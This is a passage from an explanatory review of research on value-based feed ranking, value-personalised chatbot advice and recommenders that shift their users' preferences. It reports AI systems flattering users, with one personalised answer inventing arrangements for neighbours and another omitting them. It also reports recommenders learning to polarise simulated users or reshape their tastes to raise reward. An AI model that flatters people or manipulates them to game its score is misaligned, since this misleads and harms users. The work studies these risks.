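Participants recognised their feed in 63.4% of cases, clearly above chance but well below the first experiment. Those who had changed exactly one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. The planned test for a steady decline with each extra slider was not significant. The team tested the drop after the first slider only after noticing it in the data, so it needs confirmation, although a pilot study had shown a similar pattern. Recognition did not fall much further after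 that drop, and people who could move all 19 sliders still did better than chance.

A follow-up with 69 participants replaced X's order with a random shuffle of the same posts. Recognition hardly changed with one slider (71.1%), but rose from 61.0% to 69.4% with all 19. One explanation is that X's engagement feed already reflects users' values slightly, which makes it harder to tell apart from a value-ranked feed. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the gap may also be partly due to chance.

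### What people ask to see

The values people want to see in posts can differ from their own. In the second experiment, the 47 participants with all 19 sliders had also filled in the PVQ. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues correlated each participant's slider settings with their questionnaire scores. The correlation was positive for 93.6% of these participants and averaged 0.39. People tend to ask for their own values, but a correlation of that size leaves about 85% of the variation in slider settings unexplained. A platform that set the sliders from a questionnaire would often set them differently from how the user would.

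Thirteen other people, mostly young and recruited through university mailing lists, thought aloud while they used the sliders, and their remarks suggest some reasons for the gap. Several had topics in mind rather than values. One raised achievement to get more posts about AI, which also brought up a motivational speaker they liked. Another cared about nature but turned its slider down because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Others used X for work and saw little point in sorting it by values.

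People also showed a slight tendency to raise neighbouring values on the value circle together and to avoid raising opposite ones. The average correlation between closeness on the circle and joint weighting had a magnitude of only 0.15. The sliders moved independently, so a user could turn up both tradition and independent thought without being warned that the two conflict.

### The values in engagement feeds

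To describe what X's own ranking serves, the team measured the strength of each value in the 47 participants' engagement feeds. They gave posts near the top more influence, since people are more likely to notice them:

Value strength = Σ (label of the post at position *i* ÷ log₂(*i* + 2)), with the top post at position 0

The top post counts in full, the second for 0.63 and the twentieth for 0.23. If all 20 posts expressed a value as strongly as possible, that value's strength would be about 42.

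Hedonism scored highest at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. Values that Schwartz classes as personal in focus averaged 4.14, and those with a social focus averaged 1.55. Even hedonism's score equals an average label of only about 1.3 out of 6, so these feeds expressed pleasure often but mildly.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues read this as support for the claim that optimising for engagement favours individualistic values. Their data fit the claim but cannot establish it, because the study had no chronological feed for comparison. People may post so many jokes and so much sport and celebrity news that any ordering would contain plenty of pleasure and novelty. Hedonism and stimulation are also two of the three values that GPT-4o labelled slightly less accurately than individual people did. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to label the posts the algorithm left out as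 well as those it included.

The participants' own settings produced a very different order. The team compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of posts, 0 when they agree on half, and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Tau averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds, which means the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs. Values for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

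The team's conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see is a little too strong. The comparison covers only the order of a couple of hundred posts that X had already picked for each user from everything on the network, so it misses any agreement between engagement and values that helped a post get picked. A low tau also does not show which order serves the user better, because someone may want a post for its subject, its author or its usefulness, and none of these has a slider.

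The re-ranked feeds expressed every group of values more strongly than the originals, because posts that expressed almost no values moved down. Self-transcendence rose most (4.47 points of value strength), followed by openness to change (3.83), while conservation and self-enhancement each rose by about 1.3. These averages reflect the participants' own choices, and a group with different priorities could use the same formula to fill its feeds with posts that express dominance and wealth.

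### A longer list

Nineteen broad values may miss what a particular user wants. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) instead gathered as many usable values as they could. They began with 145 from six sources: the systems of Rokeach and Hofstede, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, the list by Stray and colleagues, and two studies of what people value on Reddit and on the Chinese network Weibo. They discarded values that do not describe the content of a post ("control over your recommender"), those that no single post can show ("diversity of content") and those that depend too heavily on personal taste. This left 111. They then had a language model label posts from 100 users' feeds, merged values whose labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more, and ended up with 78.

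Their browser extension re-ranks a user's X feed as it loads. It collects about 70 posts, and GPT-4o-mini labels each one 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. The extension then calculates the same dot product of labels and weights. The whole process takes five to ten seconds. To help users choose their values, the extension offers five contrasting ones and then recommends others similar to those they pick, so they don't have to read 78 definitions at the start.

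In interviews, 12 people tried one of the six source systems and then the full library, and 10 preferred the library. Practice may account for some of this preference, because everyone used the library second, when they already knew how the extension worked.

The larger experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 44 of its 257 participants to the full library and the rest to one of the six systems. Participants had ten minutes with their feeds. Those with the library changed the weights of about 38 values on average, nearly half the total. Almost a third of them used even the least popular value, "committing", which supports the case for a long list. People commonly promoted cheerfulness, usefulness and wisdom and demoted spam. Some of these are qualities of a good post more than goals that guide a life, and Schwartz's list does not include them.

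The average weight on equality fell from 0.50 among people with a single system to 0.07 among those with the library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that users replaced equality with more precise choices, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. That is plausible, but people with 78 options and ten minutes may also just give less attention to each. Better evidence comes from the 84 people with a single system who named a value they missed. The library contained a match for 55 of them, although the two researchers who judged the matches agreed only moderately. The library had no match for the accumulation of wealth, for example, which is on Schwartz's list of 19 values.

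The two projects suggest different answers to how many values a feed should offer. Alexandria's users liked having many, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test whether users could tell the re-ranked feed from their ordinary one. In the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, people seemed to get worse at telling the two apart as soon as they changed a second value. It is therefore unclear whether someone who has set 38 weights can see the effect of those weights. Letting each user pick two or three values from a long menu might combine the advantages of both approaches, but neither team tried it.

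### Value profiles as an input

The systems described so far calculate a score from weights that a person can read. Doting instead gave book recommenders value profiles, covering the ten values of the 1992 theory, as an extra input and let the models learn how to use them. To measure alignment, Doting used a version of Kendall's tau to compare the order of the values in a reader's profile with their order in the recommended books.

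The four models were UserKNN, which recommends what similar readers liked; BPRMF, which learns a vector for every reader and book; DeepFM, a neural network that combines many features; and SASRec, a transformer that uses the sequence of books a reader has chosen. Without value profiles, their alignment averaged 0.24. The table shows the results after Doting added the profiles. Accuracy measures how well the top ten recommendations matched books the reader went on to like.

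| Model | Alignment without profiles | Alignment with profiles | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.269 | 0.327 | −46% |
| BPRMF (equal training) | 0.336 | 0.352 | −1% |
| DeepFM | 0.133 | 0.128 | −44% |
| SASRec | 0.289 | 0.327 | −30% |

Adding profiles of readers' values to BPRMF at first seemed to raise its alignment by 31%. But the version without profiles had trained for only 20 passes through the data, compared with 70 for the version with them. When both trained for 70 passes, the gain shrank to 5%, so most of the apparent benefit had come from longer training.

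With the value profiles, three of the four models became noticeably worse at predicting what readers would like. Accuracy was very low even without the profiles, so the large percentage losses were small in absolute terms. The personal profiles also led two of the models to steer many readers towards the same popular books. The share of the catalogue that UserKNN recommended to at least one reader fell from 58% to 39%, and the average popularity of its suggestions almost doubled. SASRec showed the same tendency.

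A model that receives values as a feature is still trained to fit past choices, and it uses the value profile only for that purpose. For DeepFM, adding the profile slightly reduced alignment. Explicit weights give the designer or user more direct control. The thesis did not test the lists with live readers, so nobody knows whether readers would have preferred the better-aligned ones.

### Written instructions instead of weights

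A language model can also re-order a list by following plain-language instructions instead of a fixed linear formula. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They used automated accounts to replay the viewing histories of 128 American adults and reconstruct the 30 videos YouTube would have suggested after each video. They kept the 9,848 sessions, from 97 people, that had enough political content. Three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then re-ranked the suggestions.

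When instructed only to match the viewer's recent history well, the models produced lists that were more relevant than YouTube's own, but their political range narrowed. For people who had already watched conspiratorial or extreme videos, two of the three models moved more such videos towards the top. A longer instruction was to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial and extreme content. All three models then promoted much less of that content, and their lists were still more relevant than YouTube's, though less so than with the first instruction.

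The longer instruction can express aims that would be hard to write as weights, such as widening the range of views while staying on topic, but it is less transparent than the formula. Anyone can check why post C scored 4 in the earlier example, whereas nobody can work out by hand why a language model put one video above another. The same wording also had different effects on different models. The measure of harm was rough too, since human reviewers disagreed with the automated classifier on about four in ten of the videos it called conspiratorial or extreme.

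In this case the researchers chose the values without input from the viewers. The same technique could rank a feed by a user's own written wishes, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues regard natural language as a promising replacement for sliders.

### From a re-ranked page to a working platform

Recognition was a sensible first test for Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, because a control with no visible effect is useless. But it would be a misguided goal, because the easiest feed to recognise is one ranked relentlessly for a single value, and a caring person may not want to read 20 posts in a row about caring. Participants used their feeds for only one session, so the experiments cannot show whether they would choose a value-ranked feed over X's, keep using it or be glad of it after a month. Testing whether changed feeds alter people's attitudes takes other experiments.

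All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may not read the labels or use the sliders in the same way.

The stage at which value weights are applied also matters. In these experiments it came after X had picked the posts, so if X had picked none about achievement, no slider setting could produce one. A platform could apply the weights earlier, when it gathers candidate posts from the whole network, which would give them far more influence over what people see. It would probably also keep engagement as a weighted term in the formula, since engagement brings in revenue. The influence of users' values on the ranking would then depend on the size of that term, which the company would set.

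Re-ranking may also feed back into the engagement system. If people click more on the posts that their value weights have moved to the top, a model trained on clicks may learn to select similar posts, and the pool would drift towards those values. Someone who prefers tradition could end up seeing little besides posts that express it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user's settings can push a value above or below its usual level among all users, or mixing in posts that express opposing values but still appeal widely. Either remedy would override some of what users asked for, and someone would have to decide how much to override.

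## Fitting a chatbot's answers to a person's values

A platform can re-order a feed to reflect a user's values because the posts already exist. A chatbot usually writes a single answer, so its developer has to influence what it writes. This matters most when people ask for advice, because people with different priorities may reasonably want different answers.

### Why everyone gets much the same advice

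Developers commonly shape a chatbot's answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. The score does not depend on who is asking. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer advice to stay near a sick parent and 40 prefer advice to take a job abroad. Training on the pooled ratings pushes the chatbot towards telling everyone to stay, and the 40 have no influence on what the chatbot tells people like them.

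The raters may also be few and unrepresentative. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe one project in which five contractors supplied half the ratings and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. Most raters in such projects lived in the United States. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that chatbots were already personalised, but to the raters and the companies that instructed them. A larger and more varied pool would make the average fairer, but the chatbot would still learn one stance for everyone.

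One response is to fit answers to a group, such as the residents of a country or the supporters of a party. This makes sense for simulating a population or representing a culture better, but for personal advice it risks stereotyping, since the user may differ from most of the group. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, instead fitted answers to individual value profiles, with demographic information as a comparison. Telling a model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation hardly changed how well its advice matched the user's values. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the prompt with demographics asked the model to use them "when relevant", while the prompts with values told it to make its advice consistent with those values.

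### From a value profile to an answer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh start with centred scores from the 57-item PVQ, which are positive for values above the person's own average. A language model then reads the user's question and labels the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0 (none), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (central). The system multiplies the two numbers for each value:

s = u × r = user's centred score × relevance to the question

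It selects the two values with the highest results. If every relevance label is 0, as with a purely factual question, it does not change the answer.

Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a promotion in another city or stay near her father, who is recovering from an operation. These numbers are invented, and the other 14 values have a relevance of 0.

| Value | Her centred score (u) | Relevance (r) | s |
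|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Self-direction–action | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tradition | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The system selects achievement and caring. Nature is her highest value but has no bearing on the question. If the labelling model had judged self-direction central to the question, self-direction would have scored 0.8 and replaced caring. Both selected values would then have favoured the move, so changing one label by half a point could change the advice. The labels are the same for every user, although Epstein and colleagues found that readers often disagree about which values a text expresses.

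The formula also needs an extra rule for users who rate every relevant value below their own average. Those values get negative results, while irrelevant values always get 0, so without the rule these users would receive advice based on irrelevant values.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested three ways to use the selected values. The simplest is a prompt that names and defines the two values and describes them as strongly held by the user. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores (in the example, tradition) as lower priorities.

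Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on pairs of answers, one expressing a value and one not, and calculated the typical difference between the two sets of activations. This difference is a vector that points towards the value. During writing, they added the vectors for the selected values in several of the model's middle and later layers:

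new activations = old activations + strength × (vector for value 1 + vector for value 2)

They stopped at two values because adding more diluted the effect of each and made the text less coherent.

The third method is a trained adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each value on about 137 pairs of answers. The training makes the answer that expresses the value more probable and the other answer less probable. Steering and adapters worked best when combined with the prompt.

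### Gains and costs

To test the methods, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two values from different parts of the value circle against each other. They used most for training and tuning and kept 132 for the final test. They took value profiles from a nationally representative survey of 959 Americans and selected 152 that differed as much as possible, eight for each possible top value. The selection covers the value circle well but over-represents unusual people, so the average results do not describe a typical user.

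The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It answered every test dilemma for every profile, which produced 20,064 answers per method. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. Another language model scored the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

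| What the model received | Match with the profile | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic information | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values plus adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The prompt with selected values did better than the full profile on both measures. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that a model benefits from seeing only the values relevant to the question. But their follow-up test suggests that much of the advantage came from telling the model which relevant values to give lower priority. When they removed the list of lower-priority values from the prompt, the match fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile.

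Self-enhancement values were the hardest to match. With the adapters and prompt, the correlation rose from −0.04 to 0.41 for people who put dominance first and from 0.24 to 0.61 for those who put nature first, so the improvement was larger for dominance. The model started further from the dominance group, probably because its original training favours cautious and caring advice. The full profile alone was too weak to overcome this default and raised the group's correlation only to 0.04.

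Personalisation also seemed to weaken the reasoning, by an uncertain amount. When 52 people scored a sample of the answers, they gave the unpersonalised ones 4.10 on average and those from the adapters with the prompt 3.88, a much smaller drop than in the language model's scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the language model marked some answers down for the values they expressed. The human scores are uncertain too, because people agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. Qwen3-8B, a second small model, showed the same general pattern, but activation steering with the prompt lowered its logic score to 2.74, below the level the scale defines as adequate.

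The evidence from human readers on values is even weaker. In a separate study, 51 people rated the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in answers written with the prompt and 4.44 in unpersonalised answers. This difference is small, and the study did not include the two stronger methods.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh report no ratings from the 152 people whose profiles they used. They chose not to ask users whether an answer reflected their values, because users might confuse this with the answer's other qualities. That is a sensible way to isolate value expression, but it does not show whether anyone would find the advice more useful or recognise it as suited to them.

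It is also unclear how often such a system would be needed. Among 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that sought personal advice, of which 23 contained a conflict between values. They did not count conflicts that emerged later in a conversation.

### What chatbots already know about their users

Few people will fill in a questionnaire before asking for advice, but many have already told a chatbot a great deal about themselves. ChatGPT gained a memory in April 2024, at first mainly for facts that users asked it to save. OpenAI's mid-2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines information from many past chats and keeps it up to date without users having to ask. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026, memory can also draw on a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail,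 depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary leaves some things out, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it.

Other companies can use records from outside the chat. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

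In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT's older memory system had saved about 80 users who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or change something. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and 7% contained data that EU law protects more strictly, most often health data. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the memories, and its labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators about three-quarters of the time.

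OpenAI describes memory as a way to learn a user's preferences, projects and constraints. A value profile is different, but a company could try to estimate one from the same chats, though its accuracy would vary. Jain and colleagues asked 38 American students, after two weeks of chats, how well two models had inferred their political views. Claude Sonnet 4's understanding was somewhat accurate according to 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's according to 71%.

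Values can be harder to infer than politics. Kirk and colleagues cite a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence. It also took a parent's remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign of power and conformity, though the parent may only have wanted to sleep.

### Advice or flattery

The main objection to value-matched advice is that it tells people what they already think. Such excessive agreement is called sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), defines it as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count.

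A defender of value matching can reply that values differ from opinions. Someone's priorities may count against what they are inclined to do, and a good adviser could point out which priority each option serves and what the person would give up by choosing it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh likewise say they do not aim to maximise agreement with users' decisions.

The system they tested, however, does not make trade-offs explicit in this way. Its prompts required a clear recommendation in two to four sentences and told the model not to name the values behind it. In one dilemma, the user is considering a six-month residency but organises medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and helps with a sister's newborn twins. The user writes that others could take over, but that it would be a scramble and some small harms could result. The unpersonalised model advised staying. For a user who ranked achievement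 and self-direction highly, all the value-personalised versions advised going. The version that used only the selected-value prompt wrote that arrangements seemed to be in place for the neighbours, which the user had not said. The two versions with activation steering did not mention the neighbours at all. One example proves little about the average answer, but here the personalised case for going relied partly on hiding the possible harms.

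Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots agreed inappropriately more often when given a profile of the user. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each matched to an invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the cause was information about the user and not just a longer prompt. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

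Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with memory profiles built from the students' real chats. The models judged personal dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change them significantly for GPT-5.1. The differences between models suggest that training can reduce the problem.

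The same study measured whether explanations of political topics reflected the user's own perspective. This mirroring increased only when the model could accurately infer the user's views. A value profile directly supplies information the model would otherwise have to infer, so it could make this subtler form of sycophancy more common. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, has a separate category for "value-level sycophancy", tested with questions that contain exaggerated value claims. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Schwartz profiles, so the size of the effect for value matching is unknown.

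The values a designer promotes can also produce flattery, so removing the profile would not remove all of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The team selected 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each one. Emphasising the values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

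Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier scheme that allows personalisation within limits. In the first tier, the company that provides the model must enforce restrictions that follow from the law, such as a ban on terrorist content. In the second, that company or the maker of an application may add its own restrictions and requirements. In the third, users set their preferences, which cannot override the other two tiers.

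A second-tier requirement could partly address sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must present several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether to legalise cannabis. A company could extend this to personal advice. The chatbot might still tell the woman with the job offer that her priorities favour the move, but it would also have to name those priorities and describe what her father could lose. But the second tier is optional, and a company whose users enjoy being agreed with has a commercial reason to omit such a requirement.

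## How a recommender can change the preferences it learns from

A system that adapts to a user also selects what that user sees, which can change what the user likes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They call a change in the data "auto-induced distributional shift" when the algorithm itself causes it.

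A recommender can change users' preferences even when its designer asked only for accurate predictions or more engagement. Repeated exposure may give someone a taste for a topic. When the platform retrains its model, it uses clicks that its earlier recommendations helped to produce, so the new model treats the acquired taste as the user's own. A system that learns to maximise clicks over weeks, rather than on the next item, can also get more clicks by making users easier to satisfy.

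### A ten-round example

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post per round for ten rounds, each about either topic A or topic B. The probability that the user clicks on an A post is always 0.6. The probability of clicking on a B post starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 each time the recommender shows one, up to a maximum of 0.9.

| Rounds so far | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
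|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Compared with showing A, the first two showings of B lose a total of 0.15 expected clicks, and the fourth and fifth gain them back. A system therefore scores higher with A if it counts fewer than five rounds, and higher with B if it counts more than five. Over ten rounds, showing B every time scores highest. This leaves the user with a much stronger taste for B than before, and the score doesn't measure whether that change is good for them.

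Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. Instead of a sharp cut-off like this one, it usually uses a discount factor, which makes each round count for a fixed fraction of the one before. In the example, the system would still do better with A if the factor were 0.5, but with B if it were 0.9. So a designer who raises this number, perhaps to discourage clickbait, may also create an incentive to change the user.

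### Preferences as vectors

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give the problem a general form. At time *t*, a user's preferences are a vector *u*, and each item is a vector *x* of the same length. The engagement value of an item is their dot product:

Engagement = u · x

For a user with preferences u = (0.8, 0.6), an item x has a value of u · x, so the item (1, 0) has a value of 0.8 and the item (0, 1) has a value of 0.6. When the recommender shows a list in which all the items are equally common, the user picks an item with probability proportional to e^(β × u · x), where β measures how consistently the user picks the best match. Between these two items, the user picks the better match 55% of the time when β is 1 and 69% of the time when β is 4. More consistent users therefore yield more engagement from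 the same list.

The user's internal state includes *u* and anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects to see next. After each choice, this state changes depending on both the list and the previous state. The recommender observes only the lists and the choices.

A recommender can raise *u · x* by finding items that fit the user's preferences, *u*, or by showing lists that shift *u* towards preferences that are easier to fit. A standard engagement score treats both as equally good. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could completely replace someone's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

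They tested this on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. Adapting a theory from economics, they assumed that people drift towards "convenient" preferences, which are those that the content they expect to see will satisfy. They also designed the simulation so that users chose more consistently in certain regions of the preference space. A system trained by reinforcement learning moved the users into one such region and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a system that maximised engagement one step at a time.

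Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. They also propose penalising changes that depart from a set of "safe shifts", so someone must first decide which changes are acceptable.

### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

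In this research, a system can have an incentive without having a motive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it "hidden" if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, "revealed" if it would, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. A recommender trained only on the next click has a hidden incentive to change users, because training never connects a recommendation with its later effects.

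Krueger and colleagues showed that a small change to the training procedure can reveal such an incentive. In their game, a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. They set the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, its effect on future rewards has influenced what it learned.

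Simple learners defected as intended. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this training, large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner's objective had not changed. Even without this selection, a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

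The team also built a toy news recommender. They assumed that showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users come back more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The team stresses that the drift itself follows from their assumptions, and their finding is that changing the training method increased it.

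On real platforms, selection also happens outside the learning algorithm. A company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the best retention selects for long-term effects on users, even if each version predicts only the next click. Selection among a handful of versions is much weaker than in the simulation, but it works in the same direction.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. They also warn that the problem can arise wherever a system is trained on human feedback, which would include chatbots trained on people's ratings.

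### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use a causal diagram to trace a recommender's incentive to change users' interests. On the intended path, a recommendation affects the user's clicks, which determine the reward. On a second path, a recommendation changes the user's interests, which affect later clicks and so later rewards. User tampering is learnable if a system can increase its reward through this second path. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect interests.

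This definition does not require the system to represent the user's opinions. In a simulation, researchers can test whether a system meets it, but on a live platform they could not observe the comparison world.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning system made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five types of user, "strong left", initially clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The crucial assumption was that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

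With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the system showed them what they already preferred. The system used the same strategy with types of user that were not in its training.

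A crude alternative earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a mostly harmless one did about as well. But the result also suggests that a platform might lose little engagement by ruling out polarising strategies, at least under conditions like these.

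The result depends heavily on the assumption about opposing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on research led by Christopher Bail, which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they call their version greatly simplified. If opposing posts made people more moderate, this strategy would lose clicks and training would not reward it. The model also has only five types of user and three sources, far fewer than a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best strategy. The more complex versions used in industry have no such guarantee and might not find it.

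One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original preferences predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. The system would then get no extra reward for changing those preferences. But if someone became interested in politics through friends, the system would keep recommending according to their old interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the remedy requires a way to tell changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

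### Why short-horizon systems also change users

According to X's documentation, its ranking formula scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to that post, so a post gets no extra score for building a taste that would bring more reactions later. Such a system can still change users' preferences. In the ten-round example, suppose a platform sometimes shows topics at random to learn more about its users. After B has been shown by chance three times, its click probability is 0.65. A system that always picks the topic with the higher current click probability now switches from A to B, and its recommendations then raise B's probability to 0.9. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a system that maximised engagement one step at a time shifted users in the same way as the long-horizon system, though much less.

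Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled this process in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their model, each click changes the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For items where clicks raise interest, greater interest then leads to more clicks, which creates a loop. They proved that if interest tends to rise once it is high and fall once it is low, repeatedly showing an item eventually drives interest to an extreme.

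They then simulated five recommenders. One had perfect information about the user's current interests and always showed the five items with the highest interest. It narrowed the user's interests faster than two systems that learned from clicks, and random recommendations narrowed them most slowly. The only faster system was designed to choose the most self-reinforcing items. In this model, better predictions therefore speed up the narrowing even without any planning.

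Adding some random recommendations usually slows the process, but can also speed it up by helping the system find the items whose repetition most increases the user's interest. In the model, a steady supply of new items is a more dependable remedy because it lets the system limit how often it shows each one. Jiang and colleagues describe the recommender as speeding up or slowing down a tendency that comes from the user, so their results have little bearing on people whose interest fades with repetition.

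Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real systems infer from one liked video that the user will like similar ones. Their model gives each item a score, the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, and converts it into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. They assume that users like high-scoring items slightly more than predicted and low-scoring items slightly less:

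True probability = predicted probability + γ × α × r(score)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to influence and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function r is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones, and it weakens for items the user already has a firm opinion about. For example, with a score of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 69%. The system raises its estimate after observing the user's reactions. The user's true liking then rises further, and the system has to adjust again.

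They proved that the user vector grows longer with every update, so preferences in this model never settle, and even a slight initial leaning gets stronger. This result depends largely on how the model defines a person's true liking, which is the system's prediction plus a push in the same direction. That definition leaves no room for a user with fixed tastes. The summary from Facebook (2021), where three of the researchers worked, rightly limits the claim by saying that the effect occurs "for certain user behaviors".

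Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test on a large video recommender, in which reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that weakening such feedback loops need not reduce engagement. The test does not confirm that viewers' preferences drift as the model assumes.

### What retraining adds

Retraining can also distort the platform's model of a user whose tastes have not changed. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) gives the example of items at the top of a list, which get more traffic because of their position. That traffic improves their ranking, which brings more traffic. In a simulation in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), repeated rounds of this kind shifted users' recorded profiles and made groups of users look more alike. The existing bias grew more for women, who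 were a minority in the data, than for men.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle of exposure, behaviour and training data, and adds that recommendations get steadily worse for groups who are already poorly served. It suggests showing people more varied content when the system is unsure what they would engage with, which would help the system learn about them and give neglected items a chance to be seen.

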